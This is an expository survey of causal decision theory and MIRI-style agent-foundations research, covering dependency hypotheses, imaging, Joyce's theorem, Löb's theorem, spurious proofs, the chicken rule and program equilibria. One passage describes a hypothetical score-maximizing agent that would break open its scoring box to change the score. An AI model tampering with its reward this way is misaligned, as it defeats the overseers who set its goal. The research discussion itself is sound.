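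The formula also works only if there is a fact about what outcome each act would have. Suppose the agent can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and she will toss the coin only if she bets. If she doesn't bet and there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue, and she should give each a probability of zero. The formula then absurdly gives the bet a utility of zero, the same as declining it.

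### Partitions of causal hypotheses

Lewis thought that there was often no such fact, and his version of 1981 does without it. He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. Each one spells out in full which of the things the agent cares about are affected by her present choice, and in what way. His rule is

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(A \text{ and } K),$$

where V is Jeffrey's desirability. In Newcomb's problem, four hypotheses cover the ways in which the contents of the opaque box might depend on her choice:

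| Dependency hypothesis | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever she does | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full if she takes one, empty if she takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Empty if she takes one, full if she takes both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The agent knows that the predictor has already finished with the box, so the last two rows have probability zero. If the first row has probability p, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, as before. Her choice is still evidence about whether the first or second row is true, but that evidence doesn't affect the calculation, because the rule weights each row by the probability she gives it before taking her choice into account. "Prediction right" isn't a dependency hypothesis, since it leaves open what she would find in the box if she chose differently.

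The table also shows how much the recommendation depends on the agent's causal opinions. Suppose she gives probability q to the third row, perhaps because she half believes in backward causation, and still gives zero to the fourth. One-boxing then gains q × $1,000,000 and loses $1,000, so Lewis's rule recommends it if q exceeds one in a thousand. Philosophers stipulate that q is zero when they state the problem.

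For chancy cases, Lewis took each hypothesis to specify what the chances would be if the agent performed each act. This solves the problem in the coin example, because the chance of heads would be one half even though there is no fact about how the coin would land. The bet is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50.

Brian Skyrms wanted to rely on counterfactuals as little as possible, because he found them ambiguous. He separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those she may influence, C:

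$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i) \sum_j P(C_j \mid K_i \text{ and } A)\,V(C_j \text{ and } K_i \text{ and } A).$$

The smoking case shows how the two sums work together. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10. If the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not, smoking has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining has −2. Suppose she also believes that she has an even chance of having the lesion, and that it raises her risk of cancer from 10 to 90 per cent whether or not she smokes. These beliefs fit the earlier figures if seven in eight smokers and one in eight non-smokers have the lesion. With the lesion, smoking is worth 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8, and without it 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the average is −4. The same calculation for abstaining gives −5, so according to causal decision theory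 she should smoke.

### Sobel's conditional and imaging

Gallow concludes that the "causal" in causal decision theory refers to influence, or control over whether something happens, and not to being the cause of it. None of the formulas so far gives an act credit only for what it causes, although the word "causal" suggests that stricter theory. Gallow discusses an example of Brian Hedden's in which an agent wants a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one away and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the breakage, but the window will break whatever she does, so throwing only wastes her energy.

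Jordan Howard Sobel did write causation into his conditional. According to Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Sobel counted "if A, then B" as true in two situations: B is true and would remain true if the agent did A, or B is false but would become true as a causal consequence of A. He then summed over whole worlds instead of outcomes:

$$U(A) = \sum_w P(A \;\Box\!\!\to w)\,V(w).$$

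An example from Cian Dorr shows why one might want to count only what an act causes. Frank has devoted his life to defending a true deterministic theory of physics, and he is fairly sure that he won't give $1,000 to charity today. In a deterministic world, a different choice requires either a different past or a breach of the actual laws. Lewis held the past fixed and accepted a small breach, which he called a miracle. By Lewis's standards, if Frank had given the money, Frank's theory would have been false and his life's work a mistake. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, this counts against donating. On a version of Sobel's theory that sums over outcomes, it does not, because the donation would not have caused Frank's theory to be false.

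But Schwarz argues that the causal clause either adds nothing or gives the wrong utilities. A whole world includes its own past, which no present act brings about. If whole worlds therefore can't be causal consequences of an act, the only worlds that count are those where the agent performs the act, each weighted by her probability for that world. Someone who is 90 per cent sure she will take 50 cents when she could have a dollar would then value the 50 cents at 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 and the dollar at 0.1 × $1 = $0.10. If whole worlds can always be causal consequences, Sobel's conditional is just the ordinary counterfactual. If only some can, the weights add up to less than one, which moves the act's utility towards zero for no good reason. Schwarz suspects that Sobel never meant his conditional to be stronger than the ordinary counterfactual.

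Sobel's more lasting contribution was to allow for chance. He let the conditional say that if A were the case, C might be the case with a chance of x. This amounts to an operation called imaging, which Lewis had introduced in 1976. An imaging function takes a world W and an act A and returns a probability distribution W^A over the worlds where the agent does A. The agent's probability for C, imaged on A, is

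$$P^A(C) = \sum_W P(W)\,W^A(C),$$

and the utility of A is the sum of P^A(W) × V(W) over all worlds.

Conditional probability discards the worlds where she does not do A and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded world to the A-worlds nearest to it. Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem is as likely to take one box as both, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time:

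| World | Original probability | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Among the worlds in which she takes one box, "one box, empty" is most like "both boxes, empty", because the contents are the same. Imaging on one-boxing therefore moves the whole 0.495 probability of "both boxes, empty" to "one box, empty". The probability that the box is full stays at one half, so one-boxing is worth $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing also leaves that probability at one half, so two-boxing is worth $501,000.

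### Interventions on causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's character affects both her act and the prediction, the prediction affects the contents of the box, and the contents and the act together fix how much she wins. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from MIRI, describes the recipe that turns such a graph into a decision theory: find the node for the act, cut the arrows leading into it, set it to the act under consideration, and work out the effects along the remaining arrows. The operation is called an intervention. Its formula is

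$$P(S \mid do(A)) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(S \mid A \text{ and } c),$$

where c ranges over the possible values of the direct causes of the act. This has the form of Skyrms's rule, with c playing the part of K. Once the arrow from character to act is gone, setting the act to "one box" tells us nothing about her character, and so nothing about the prediction.

Treating the agent's options as interventions from the start, and applying evidential decision theory to them, might avoid the need for the special operation. The Causal Markov Condition, a standard axiom about causal graphs, implies that interventions are probabilistically independent of whatever they do not affect. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern warns that this independence can fail for an agent with what he calls exotic evidence, which is evidence about variables causally downstream of the intervention.

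### Where the versions agree

In the paper that introduced dependency hypotheses, Lewis set out to show that causal decision theorists disagreed less than they seemed to. If every counterfactual about outcomes has a definite answer, a dependency hypothesis is a list giving one outcome for each act, like a row of the table above. The probability that she would win $1,000,000 if she took one box is the total probability of the rows with $1,000,000 in the one-box column. Both formulas add up the same rows, and they give the same total even though Gibbard and Harper's groups the rows by outcome first and Lewis's adds them one at a time.

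Gallow proves that Lewis's partition and Skyrms's give the same utilities if one subdivides the other, provided that each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances and that the agent's probabilities match those chances. Gallow also proves that imaging agrees with both if W^A is the distribution of chances that would obtain at W if the agent did A. Armendt counted four versions of causal decision theory (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Sobel's) and called them very much alike in spirit, but thought their differences philosophically significant.

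The equivalences can fail in at least three ways. First, there may be no fact even about the chances. James Joyce asks what the objective chance is that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist, and answers that nothing in the actual world settles it. Lewis's hypotheses then have a gap. Joyce's imaged probabilities only have to give an event at least the chance the agent expects it would have, and its negation at least the chance she expects the negation would have. Lewis saw that his theory and Sobel's would differ in this case and left the choice between them for later.

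The versions can also give different values when the agent has evidence about the future. Suppose she can pay $6 for a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and a fairly reliable crystal ball has shown her the coin landing heads. Her probability for heads given that she bets is 0.9, although the chance would be 0.5. If the dependency hypotheses specify only chances, Lewis's rule still uses her conditional probability within each hypothesis, so the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − $6 = $3. Imaging by chances gives 0.5 × $10 − $6 = −$1.

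The third way concerns acts she is certain she won't perform. The desirability of "A and K" is a conditional expectation, so it is undefined when A has probability zero, just as in evidential decision theory. Counterfactuals and imaging avoid this problem because a world where she does something else still has a nearest world where she does A.

### Joyce's theorem

Joyce noticed that all these theories have the same structure. Each starts from the agent's probabilities P, supposes that she does A, and computes the expected value of the result:

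$$U(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\,V(W).$$

The map from P and A to P_A is a supposition function. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a definition slightly more permissive than Joyce's, with just two conditions. P_A must be a probability function, and P_A(A) must equal 1. The theories differ only in which function they use:

| Theory | P_A(X) |
|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | $P(X \mid A)$ |
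| Gibbard and Harper | $P(A \;\Box\!\!\to X)$ |
| Lewis and Skyrms | $\sum_K P(K)\,P(X \mid A \text{ and } K)$ |
| Sobel | $\sum_W P(W)\,W^A(X)$ |

Both conditions exclude real mistakes. If P_A is not a probability function, the weights may not add up to one. This was the problem with the coin whose counterfactuals were all untrue and with Sobel's causal clause. If P_A(A) is less than 1, the agent judges the act partly by worlds in which she doesn't perform it. So Gibbard and Harper's entry belongs in the table only if their conditional obeys a suitable logic, including the law that for any X, either X would be true if she did A or its negation would.

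With a supposition function, the agent can also divide the possibilities into states however she likes without changing her evaluation of an act, as long as she calculates each state's probability and value under the same supposition. Lewis calculated neither under a supposition, so he had to restrict his rule to states that are dependency hypotheses.

For a long time, causal decision theorists had no representation theorem they considered as good as Bolker's, which supported evidential decision theory. Armendt published one for causal decision theory in 1986, but Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, still called the lack of an adequate one the theory's main foundational shortcoming. He held that no decision theory is complete without such a theorem, because it shows what maximising expected utility requires of particular beliefs and desires.

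Joyce's theorem resembles Bolker's, but it has two primitives, probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition. For example, an agent might judge that she is more likely to be late supposing that she takes the car than supposing that she takes the train, and she might prefer having an umbrella supposing that she walks to having one supposing that she drives. If her judgements of both kinds satisfy the axioms, some supposition function and some utility function represent them, and she ranks acts by the formula for U(A) above. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that supposing A keeps her probabilities coherent and makes A certain, so he doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it carries over to FDT. The axioms allow supposition to work by either conditional probability or imaging, so the theorem does not settle Newcomb's problem.

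With a definition of the whole family, philosophers can prove what no member of it can do. Elga describes two choices, adapted from Arif Ahmed, for an agent who thinks it more likely than not that a deterministic theory D is true. In the first, she raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny it, and she cares only about being right, so she should raise it. In the second, she badly wants a proposition H to be true and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world in 1900 was such that, given D, she raises her hand now. Nothing she does can influence the year 1900, so by the reasoning that favours two-boxing she should keep her hand down.

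No supposition function gives both verdicts. For the theory to recommend affirming D, the function must make D more probable supposing she raises her hand than the falsity of D is supposing she keeps it down. But if D is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down. So H is at least as probable as D supposing she raises her hand, and no more probable than the falsity of D supposing she keeps it down. H is therefore more probable supposing she raises her hand, and if she wants H badly enough, the theory recommends raising it in the second case too. A causal decision theorist has to give up one of the two verdicts, deny that both cases are genuine decisions, or abandon the formula.

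### What the theory takes as given

Every version of causal decision theory (CDT) needs an input that its formula does not supply. The counterfactual version needs a similarity relation between worlds. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers, Volume II*, analyses similarity as a mixture of matching particular facts and conforming to the actual laws, but this leaves their relative weights unsettled. The partition rule needs a way to identify dependency hypotheses, and imaging needs a distribution W^A for every world and act. The interventionist version needs a causal graph, and the MIRI paper calls CDT underspecified because it is not obvious how to construct one.

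Lewis tried to explain much of this in more basic terms. He analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, counterfactuals in terms of similarity between possible worlds, and laws in terms of the simplest and strongest summary of the facts. He admitted that he had no satisfactory account of chance, a problem he called the "big bad bug". This problem affects his decision theory because his dependency hypotheses are about chances.

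Philosophers nonetheless regard the theory as fully stated, mainly because they count these inputs as part of the decision problem. An agent has opinions about what depends on what, as she does about other matters, and a theory of choice specifies how she should act on them. Once she has a supposition function and a utility function, every act has a definite value. Lewis and Joyce deliberately left the analysis of causation open so that people who disagreed about it could accept the same rule of choice. Lewis called such disagreements "small matters" compared with what causal decision theorists had in common.

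Some evidential decision theorists are more critical. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that their theory has an advantage because probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence, and it quotes Bertrand Russell's wish to expel the word "cause" from philosophy. FDT's defenders call the causal structure a promissory note. The complaint has little force in Newcomb's problem, since everyone agrees that the choice does not affect the contents of the box, and any version of CDT that respects this recommends taking both boxes. It has more force in Frank's case. Under Gibbard and Harper's formula, whether he should give $1,000 to charity can depend on whether a different choice would have required a different past or a small miracle, and it ought not to depend on that.

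## Writing a decision theory as a program

Causal decision theorists let the agent's own beliefs determine what depends on her act. A programmer implementing the theory must also write the code that forms those beliefs. Agent-foundations researchers therefore want to replace the "would" in "what would happen if she did A" with something a machine could compute from a description of the world.

Yudkowsky made this complaint in 2008 about philosophers' use of modal logic, the logic of "possible" and "necessary". He thought that a philosopher who explains "could" by talking about possible worlds has only replaced one unexplained term with another. An engineer building a mind out of transistors needs to know what calculation the machine performs when it treats an option as possible. The complaint doesn't cover all modal logic, only symbols that nobody knows how to compute. Computer scientists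 use modal logic to verify hardware and software, and agent-foundations researchers later adopted a version in which the box symbol means exactly "it is provable that".

### The case for the program test

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a man hidden inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the exhaustive search that defines perfect chess, and 47 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky argues in his article *unbounded analysis* that Poe could not have written a chess program, however large the machine, because he had no idea of a search tree.

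Yudkowsky also imagines a philosopher of chess who holds that the ideal player makes the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and uses a symbol for this quantity throughout a very formal-looking paper. A programmer who tries to implement the theory can write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, but she has nothing to put in the function that computes goodness. Yudkowsky calls this the "Can I write code yet?" test, and thinks people can apply it at a whiteboard with practice.

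Soares and Fallenstein apply the test to choice. A program would go through the available acts, calculate the utility that would result from each, and pick the act with the highest utility. The loop and the comparison are easy to write, but the hard part is writing a function that describes what would happen if a deterministic program produced an output other than its actual one.

MIRI gives a similar example with a simpler goal. Nobody knows how to write a program that would fill the universe with diamond, even if it could run on a computer the size of Jupiter. But researchers know how to write one that would get the highest possible score from an indestructible box that hands out scores. It would consider every program that might be controlling the box, discard those that don't fit the scores so far, and choose the actions that the rest predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible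 because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and change the score. So the method works only while the agent stays separate from the thing it is trying to influence.

Some readers of MIRI's post doubted that unlimited computing power was a good place to start. One suggested that it draws attention to the wrong problems, because a mind with infinite resources can use a single, perfectly detailed model of the world, whereas a real one must switch between rough models. Soares replied to another critic that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. He also cited the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on many hand-written rules until Judea Pearl and others supplied a theory of probabilistic reasoning. The critic answered that Pearl's methods had replaced those systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks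 were replacing most of the rest. The success of neural networks since 2015 supports the critic's view of how people would build capable machines. It has less bearing on Soares's main point, because building a network that makes good choices doesn't give us a definition of a good choice.

Yudkowsky admits that unbounded analysis can go wrong, and he suggests that a paper is suspect if it was too easy to write. A researcher may simplify away the thing that was confusing, or put it into an extra term that she never says how to calculate. By this description, the map of logical dependence that functional decision theory (FDT) requires is such a term.

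### Criterion or procedure

A philosopher can object that the program test confuses a criterion of right choice with a procedure for choosing. "Buy the share that will rise most this year" is a clear criterion for the most profitable purchase, although nobody knows how to follow it. If causal decision theory (CDT) is a criterion of this kind, there is no reason to expect it to include a program for making choices.

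Soares and Fallenstein write their procedure in the notation of programs, but it uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. They defend the procedure as a definition of what it means to choose the best policy, so in effect they are offering a criterion too.

They are really demanding that the criterion contain no undefined terms. The rule about shares satisfies this demand, because share prices determine which share rose most. "Choose the act that would have the best result" does not satisfy it until someone defines "would". A causal decision theorist will reply that the agent's supposition function defines it and is part of the decision problem, but that is the point in dispute. The objection has more force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who define a rational agent as one who follows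 a particular decision procedure.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, defined "would" for some simple worlds in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on ideas of Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai. In his model, the whole world is a program U that returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent is a smaller program A, which U runs as part of its calculation. A can read U's text and its own. A program can reproduce its own text through a trick called quining. The world is deterministic, and A has complete information about it.

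Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, where A outputs 1 to take one box and 2 to take both:

```
U():
    if A() = 1, set opaque to 1,000,000
    otherwise, set opaque to 0
    if A() = 1, return opaque
    otherwise, return opaque + 1,000
```

The first two lines are the predictor, and the last two are the agent's choice. The predictor is infallible because it makes its forecast by running A.

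A can't find out what it will get by running U, since U would run A, which would run U again, and so on for ever. It looks for proofs instead. It uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can prove facts about what a program returns. A goes through every proof up to some fixed length and notes each one that ends in a statement of the form

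$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; U() = u.$$

It then finds the statement with the largest u and outputs the corresponding a.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose first that A() = 1. Then U sets the opaque box to 1,000,000 and returns that amount, which proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000. Now suppose that A() = 2. Then U sets the opaque box to 0 and returns 0 + 1,000, which proves A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Neither proof depends on how A works. The larger number is 1,000,000, so A outputs 1 and U returns 1,000,000.

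The arrow in these statements is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. Since A does not output 2, A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 is true, but so is A() = 2 → U() = 50,000,000. A will not find a proof of the second statement. If it did, it would output 2, taking both boxes and making the "if" part true. U would then have to return 50,000,000, which it cannot do, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. A acts on the statement it has proved with the largest u, which makes that statement's "if" part true, so A receives exactly u. A therefore gets at least 1,000,000 as long as the proof that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 is short enough for A to find.

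The weak point is the limit on the length of proofs. A programmer has to choose it in advance, and she cannot tell from the text of U how long the useful proofs will be. Removing the limit and letting A stop searching once it has proved a value for each act avoids this problem, but such an agent can needlessly give up money, for a reason that involves a theorem of mathematical logic.

### Löb's theorem

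Let □P mean "Peano arithmetic proves P". (This box has nothing to do with the one in the counterfactual arrow □→.) In 1955 Martin Löb proved that

$$\text{if Peano arithmetic proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

In the words of nLab's *Löb's theorem*, it is enough "to prove the proposition under the assumption that it is provable".

The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof in Peano arithmetic, then P is true. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes this about every P, but by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that 0 = 1 has no proof, so Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove its own consistency only if it can also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

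Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. Then it can reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, then so is □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then so is □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P. So □L → □P.
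3. By assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so L is now proved.
5. Since L is proved, □L is provable too, and step 3 then gives P.

Löb's theorem requires a *proof* of □P → P, and the truth of □P → P is not enough. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky poses a puzzle in which the theorem seems to imply that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1. The argument mistakenly treats the theorem as establishing the formula (□P → P) → P. Step 5 fails if one has only assumed □P → P, because L would then follow from that assumption and might not be provable in Peano arithmetic alone.

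### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent must choose between $5 and $10. The world program U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. The agent has a list of possible comparisons between the two acts, each of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y". It uses a halting oracle to check, in order, whether each comparison is provable in Peano arithmetic. It acts on the first provable one, taking $5 if x is greater than y and $10 otherwise.

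Suppose that the list happens to begin with this comparison, C:

$$A() = 5 \rightarrow U() = 5, \quad \text{and} \quad A() = 10 \rightarrow U() = 0.$$

C looks plainly wrong, since taking the $10 pays $10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves it:

1. Suppose C is provable.
2. Then the agent acts on C, because C is first on the list. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes $5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of C true.
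4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of C has a false "if" part and is true as well.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves □C → C.
6. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

The oracle therefore confirms that C is provable, and the agent takes $5. C is true, and its proof is valid but spurious, meaning that it proves an act has a bad outcome and is valid only because the agent does not take that act. Peano arithmetic also proves the intended comparison, with 10 in place of 0, but the agent stops before reaching it.

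The agent would have taken $10 if the genuine comparison had come first, so its success depends on the order of its list. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. The separate program is malicious and supplies a spurious proof. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem of spurious proofs. Another discussion, *pitfalls with proofs*, concerns an agent that would take a certain act X if it found any proof that it will take X. The statement "if it is provable that I take X, then I take X" is then provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent takes X, however bad X is.

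Restricting the agent to short proofs does not always protect it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources to write and check proofs.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed that an agent should immediately take any act that it can prove it will not take. The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) first checks, for each act a, whether its formal system proves A() ≠ a. If the system proves this for some act, the agent outputs that act immediately. Otherwise it finds a provable value for each act and takes the act with the highest value. Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe".

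The chicken rule blocks the circular reasoning in the $5 and $10 case. Suppose C were provable and the agent checked the $10 act first. Together, C and the honest comparison imply that if the agent takes $10, U returns both 0 and 10. That is impossible, so Peano arithmetic would prove that the agent does not take $10. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take it, and C would be false. So if Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it cannot prove C. Only the honest comparison remains, and the agent takes $10. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leaves 1,000,000 and 1,000 as the only provable values, so the agent takes one box.

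Slepnev's agent needs an oracle, so no possible computer could run it. Before the agent can move past the first step, it has to determine that there is no proof of A() ≠ a, and no finite search can establish that. The oracle also means that the agent's own formal system cannot prove what the agent will choose, even though the choice is fully determined. Our proof that the agent takes one box assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

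A second drawback is that the agent depends completely on its axioms being true. Suppose a cautious programmer adds the axiom "A never outputs 3", because output 3 would be a disaster. The agent can then prove that it will not output 3, which causes it to output 3 immediately.

### Searching for the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein avoid a separate chicken rule by fixing the order of the search. Their procedure starts with the best possible outcome and checks, for each policy in turn, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the policy leads to it. If there is no such proof for any policy, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. They call the procedure proof-based UDT because it chooses among policies.

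With $5 and $10 on the table, the procedure first checks whether taking $5 provably yields 10. No such proof exists, because if one did, the agent would take $5 and receive 5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. The procedure then checks whether taking $10 provably yields 10. This is easy to prove, so the agent takes $10 without considering whether taking $10 might yield 0.

This order works for much the same reason as the chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would not adopt some policy, it would also prove that adopting it would lead to the best outcome, since anything follows from a contradiction. The search would then stop at the best outcome, and the agent would either adopt the policy it provably rejects or get the best outcome another way. Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. According to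 MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the work, playing chicken against possible spurious proofs is the only way to guarantee that such agents choose optimally.

The best-first search still needs an oracle, as well as a finite list of outcomes ranked in advance. It ignores good outcomes it cannot prove, however likely they are. Suppose the agent can take $5 for certain or bet on a coin that is almost sure to land heads, winning $10 if it does. It cannot prove that the bet pays $10, but it can prove that declining pays $5, so it declines. If it can prove nothing about any policy, it falls back on alphabetical decision theory and adopts whichever policy comes first.

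### Other ways to exclude spurious proofs

Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested repairs that would not need an oracle. One was to ignore a conditional if the quickest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee that the agent chooses well would then depend on the exact order in which it lists proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about that in general.

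Another suggestion was to add a little randomness, so that every act has some chance of happening. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem there is a 1 per cent chance that a coin toss replaces A's output, and that A would otherwise take both boxes. If one coin toss replaces both the prediction and the choice, the predictor has predicted one-boxing whenever the agent takes one box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000, as it should be on this approach. But if the prediction and the choice are randomized independently, the probability that the predictor forecast two-boxing is 99.5 per cent even when the agent takes one box. One-boxing is then worth 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000, and two-boxing is worth $6,000.

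Independent errors give two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage it has under CDT, because they cut the link between the choice and the prediction, as an intervention would. To favor one-boxing instead, the programmer must decide which parts of the world should fail together. Slepnev objected that such correlated errors were unrealistic in cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where two separate agents each decide whether to cooperate.

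### What remains undefined

Within its limits, Slepnev's model is more exact than any version of CDT about what depends on the agent's choice. Nobody has to draw a causal graph or mark where the world contains a copy of the agent. If the predictor runs a rewritten version of A, the agent can still take this into account, provided Peano arithmetic proves that the two programs give the same output. The agent supposes that it takes an act a by, in effect, adding A() = a to its axioms and seeing what follows. The chicken rule guarantees that the enlarged axioms are consistent, even for acts the agent will not take. The agent's choice is also optimal in the sense that if the formal system proves that one act is best, the agent takes it.

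Slepnev acknowledged that the model covers few problems. He thought it worked for "fair" problems, in which there are easy proofs about what each act leads to. One easy case is a prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs, where two identical agents can each prove that the other will do the same. He said in the comments that researchers had "no foothold at all" for games with unequal payoffs.

A proof-based agent can do badly even when every outcome is provable. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent proves that writing 1 pays $1 and that anything higher pays nothing,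 so it writes 1. Because the agent can predict her, it ends up with $1 while the human, a weaker reasoner, gets $9.

The method also fails when one program evaluates the options of another. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the best-first procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. An agent evaluating its own options avoids this error because it would act on the spurious proof and so refute it, whereas the program that always outputs "Low" does not act on proofs. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether asking what would happen if such a program "chose" High makes any more sense than asking the same about a rock with "Low"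 written on it.

This failure suggests that the model does not explain what makes a conditional a good guide to choice, since being true is not enough. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2, and an agent that relies on a module to estimate how likely various conditionals are to be true. The module gives a high probability to "if act 1, then 1" and to "if act 2, then 5", so the agent chooses act 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first because the agent did not perform act 1, so a test of the module's accuracy could find no fault in it. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem by relying on provable conditionals instead of merely true ones, together with a rule that keeps the spurious ones unprovable. This excludes bad conditionals but does not explain what the good ones mean.

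The gap becomes harder to avoid once the agent must weigh probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein would like the agent to calculate its expected utility conditional on A() = a. But A() = a is mathematically false for any act the agent will not take, so conditioning on it may bring back evidential decision theory's problem with acts of probability zero. Filling the gap would require saying which laws of logic fail when a deterministic program outputs something it does not output, and how that failure affects every other program. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that these questions were meaningful.

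## Agents defined in the logic of provability

Most of the proof-based agents described so far have no opponent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied games between two such agents, each of which searches for proofs about the other. The paper grew out of a MIRI workshop. It is probably the clearest example of what agent-foundations researchers mean by rigour, because a formula defines each agent and a computer can work out what any two of them will do against each other.

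### A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Critch uses these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. In the one-shot version, they play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

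Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each found a program that can safely cooperate in this game. The program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because a player who replaced hers would face defection and get at most 1 instead of 2. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can achieve any feasible payoffs in any game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to.

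CliqueBot is fragile, however. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other, as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out. Even an extra comment in one copy's code would end cooperation.

One alternative is a program that runs its opponent and copies the result, but two of these would run each other forever. This problem is related to an objection by the economist Karl Wärneryd, who argues in *Observable Strategies* (2009) that, strictly speaking, there can be no game in which the players observe each other's strategies. If a strategy could be any rule for responding to the opponent's strategy, n strategies would allow 2ⁿ such rules, which is always more than n. Programs avoid the contradiction because no program implements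 most of these rules, but the drawback is that some programs never give an answer.
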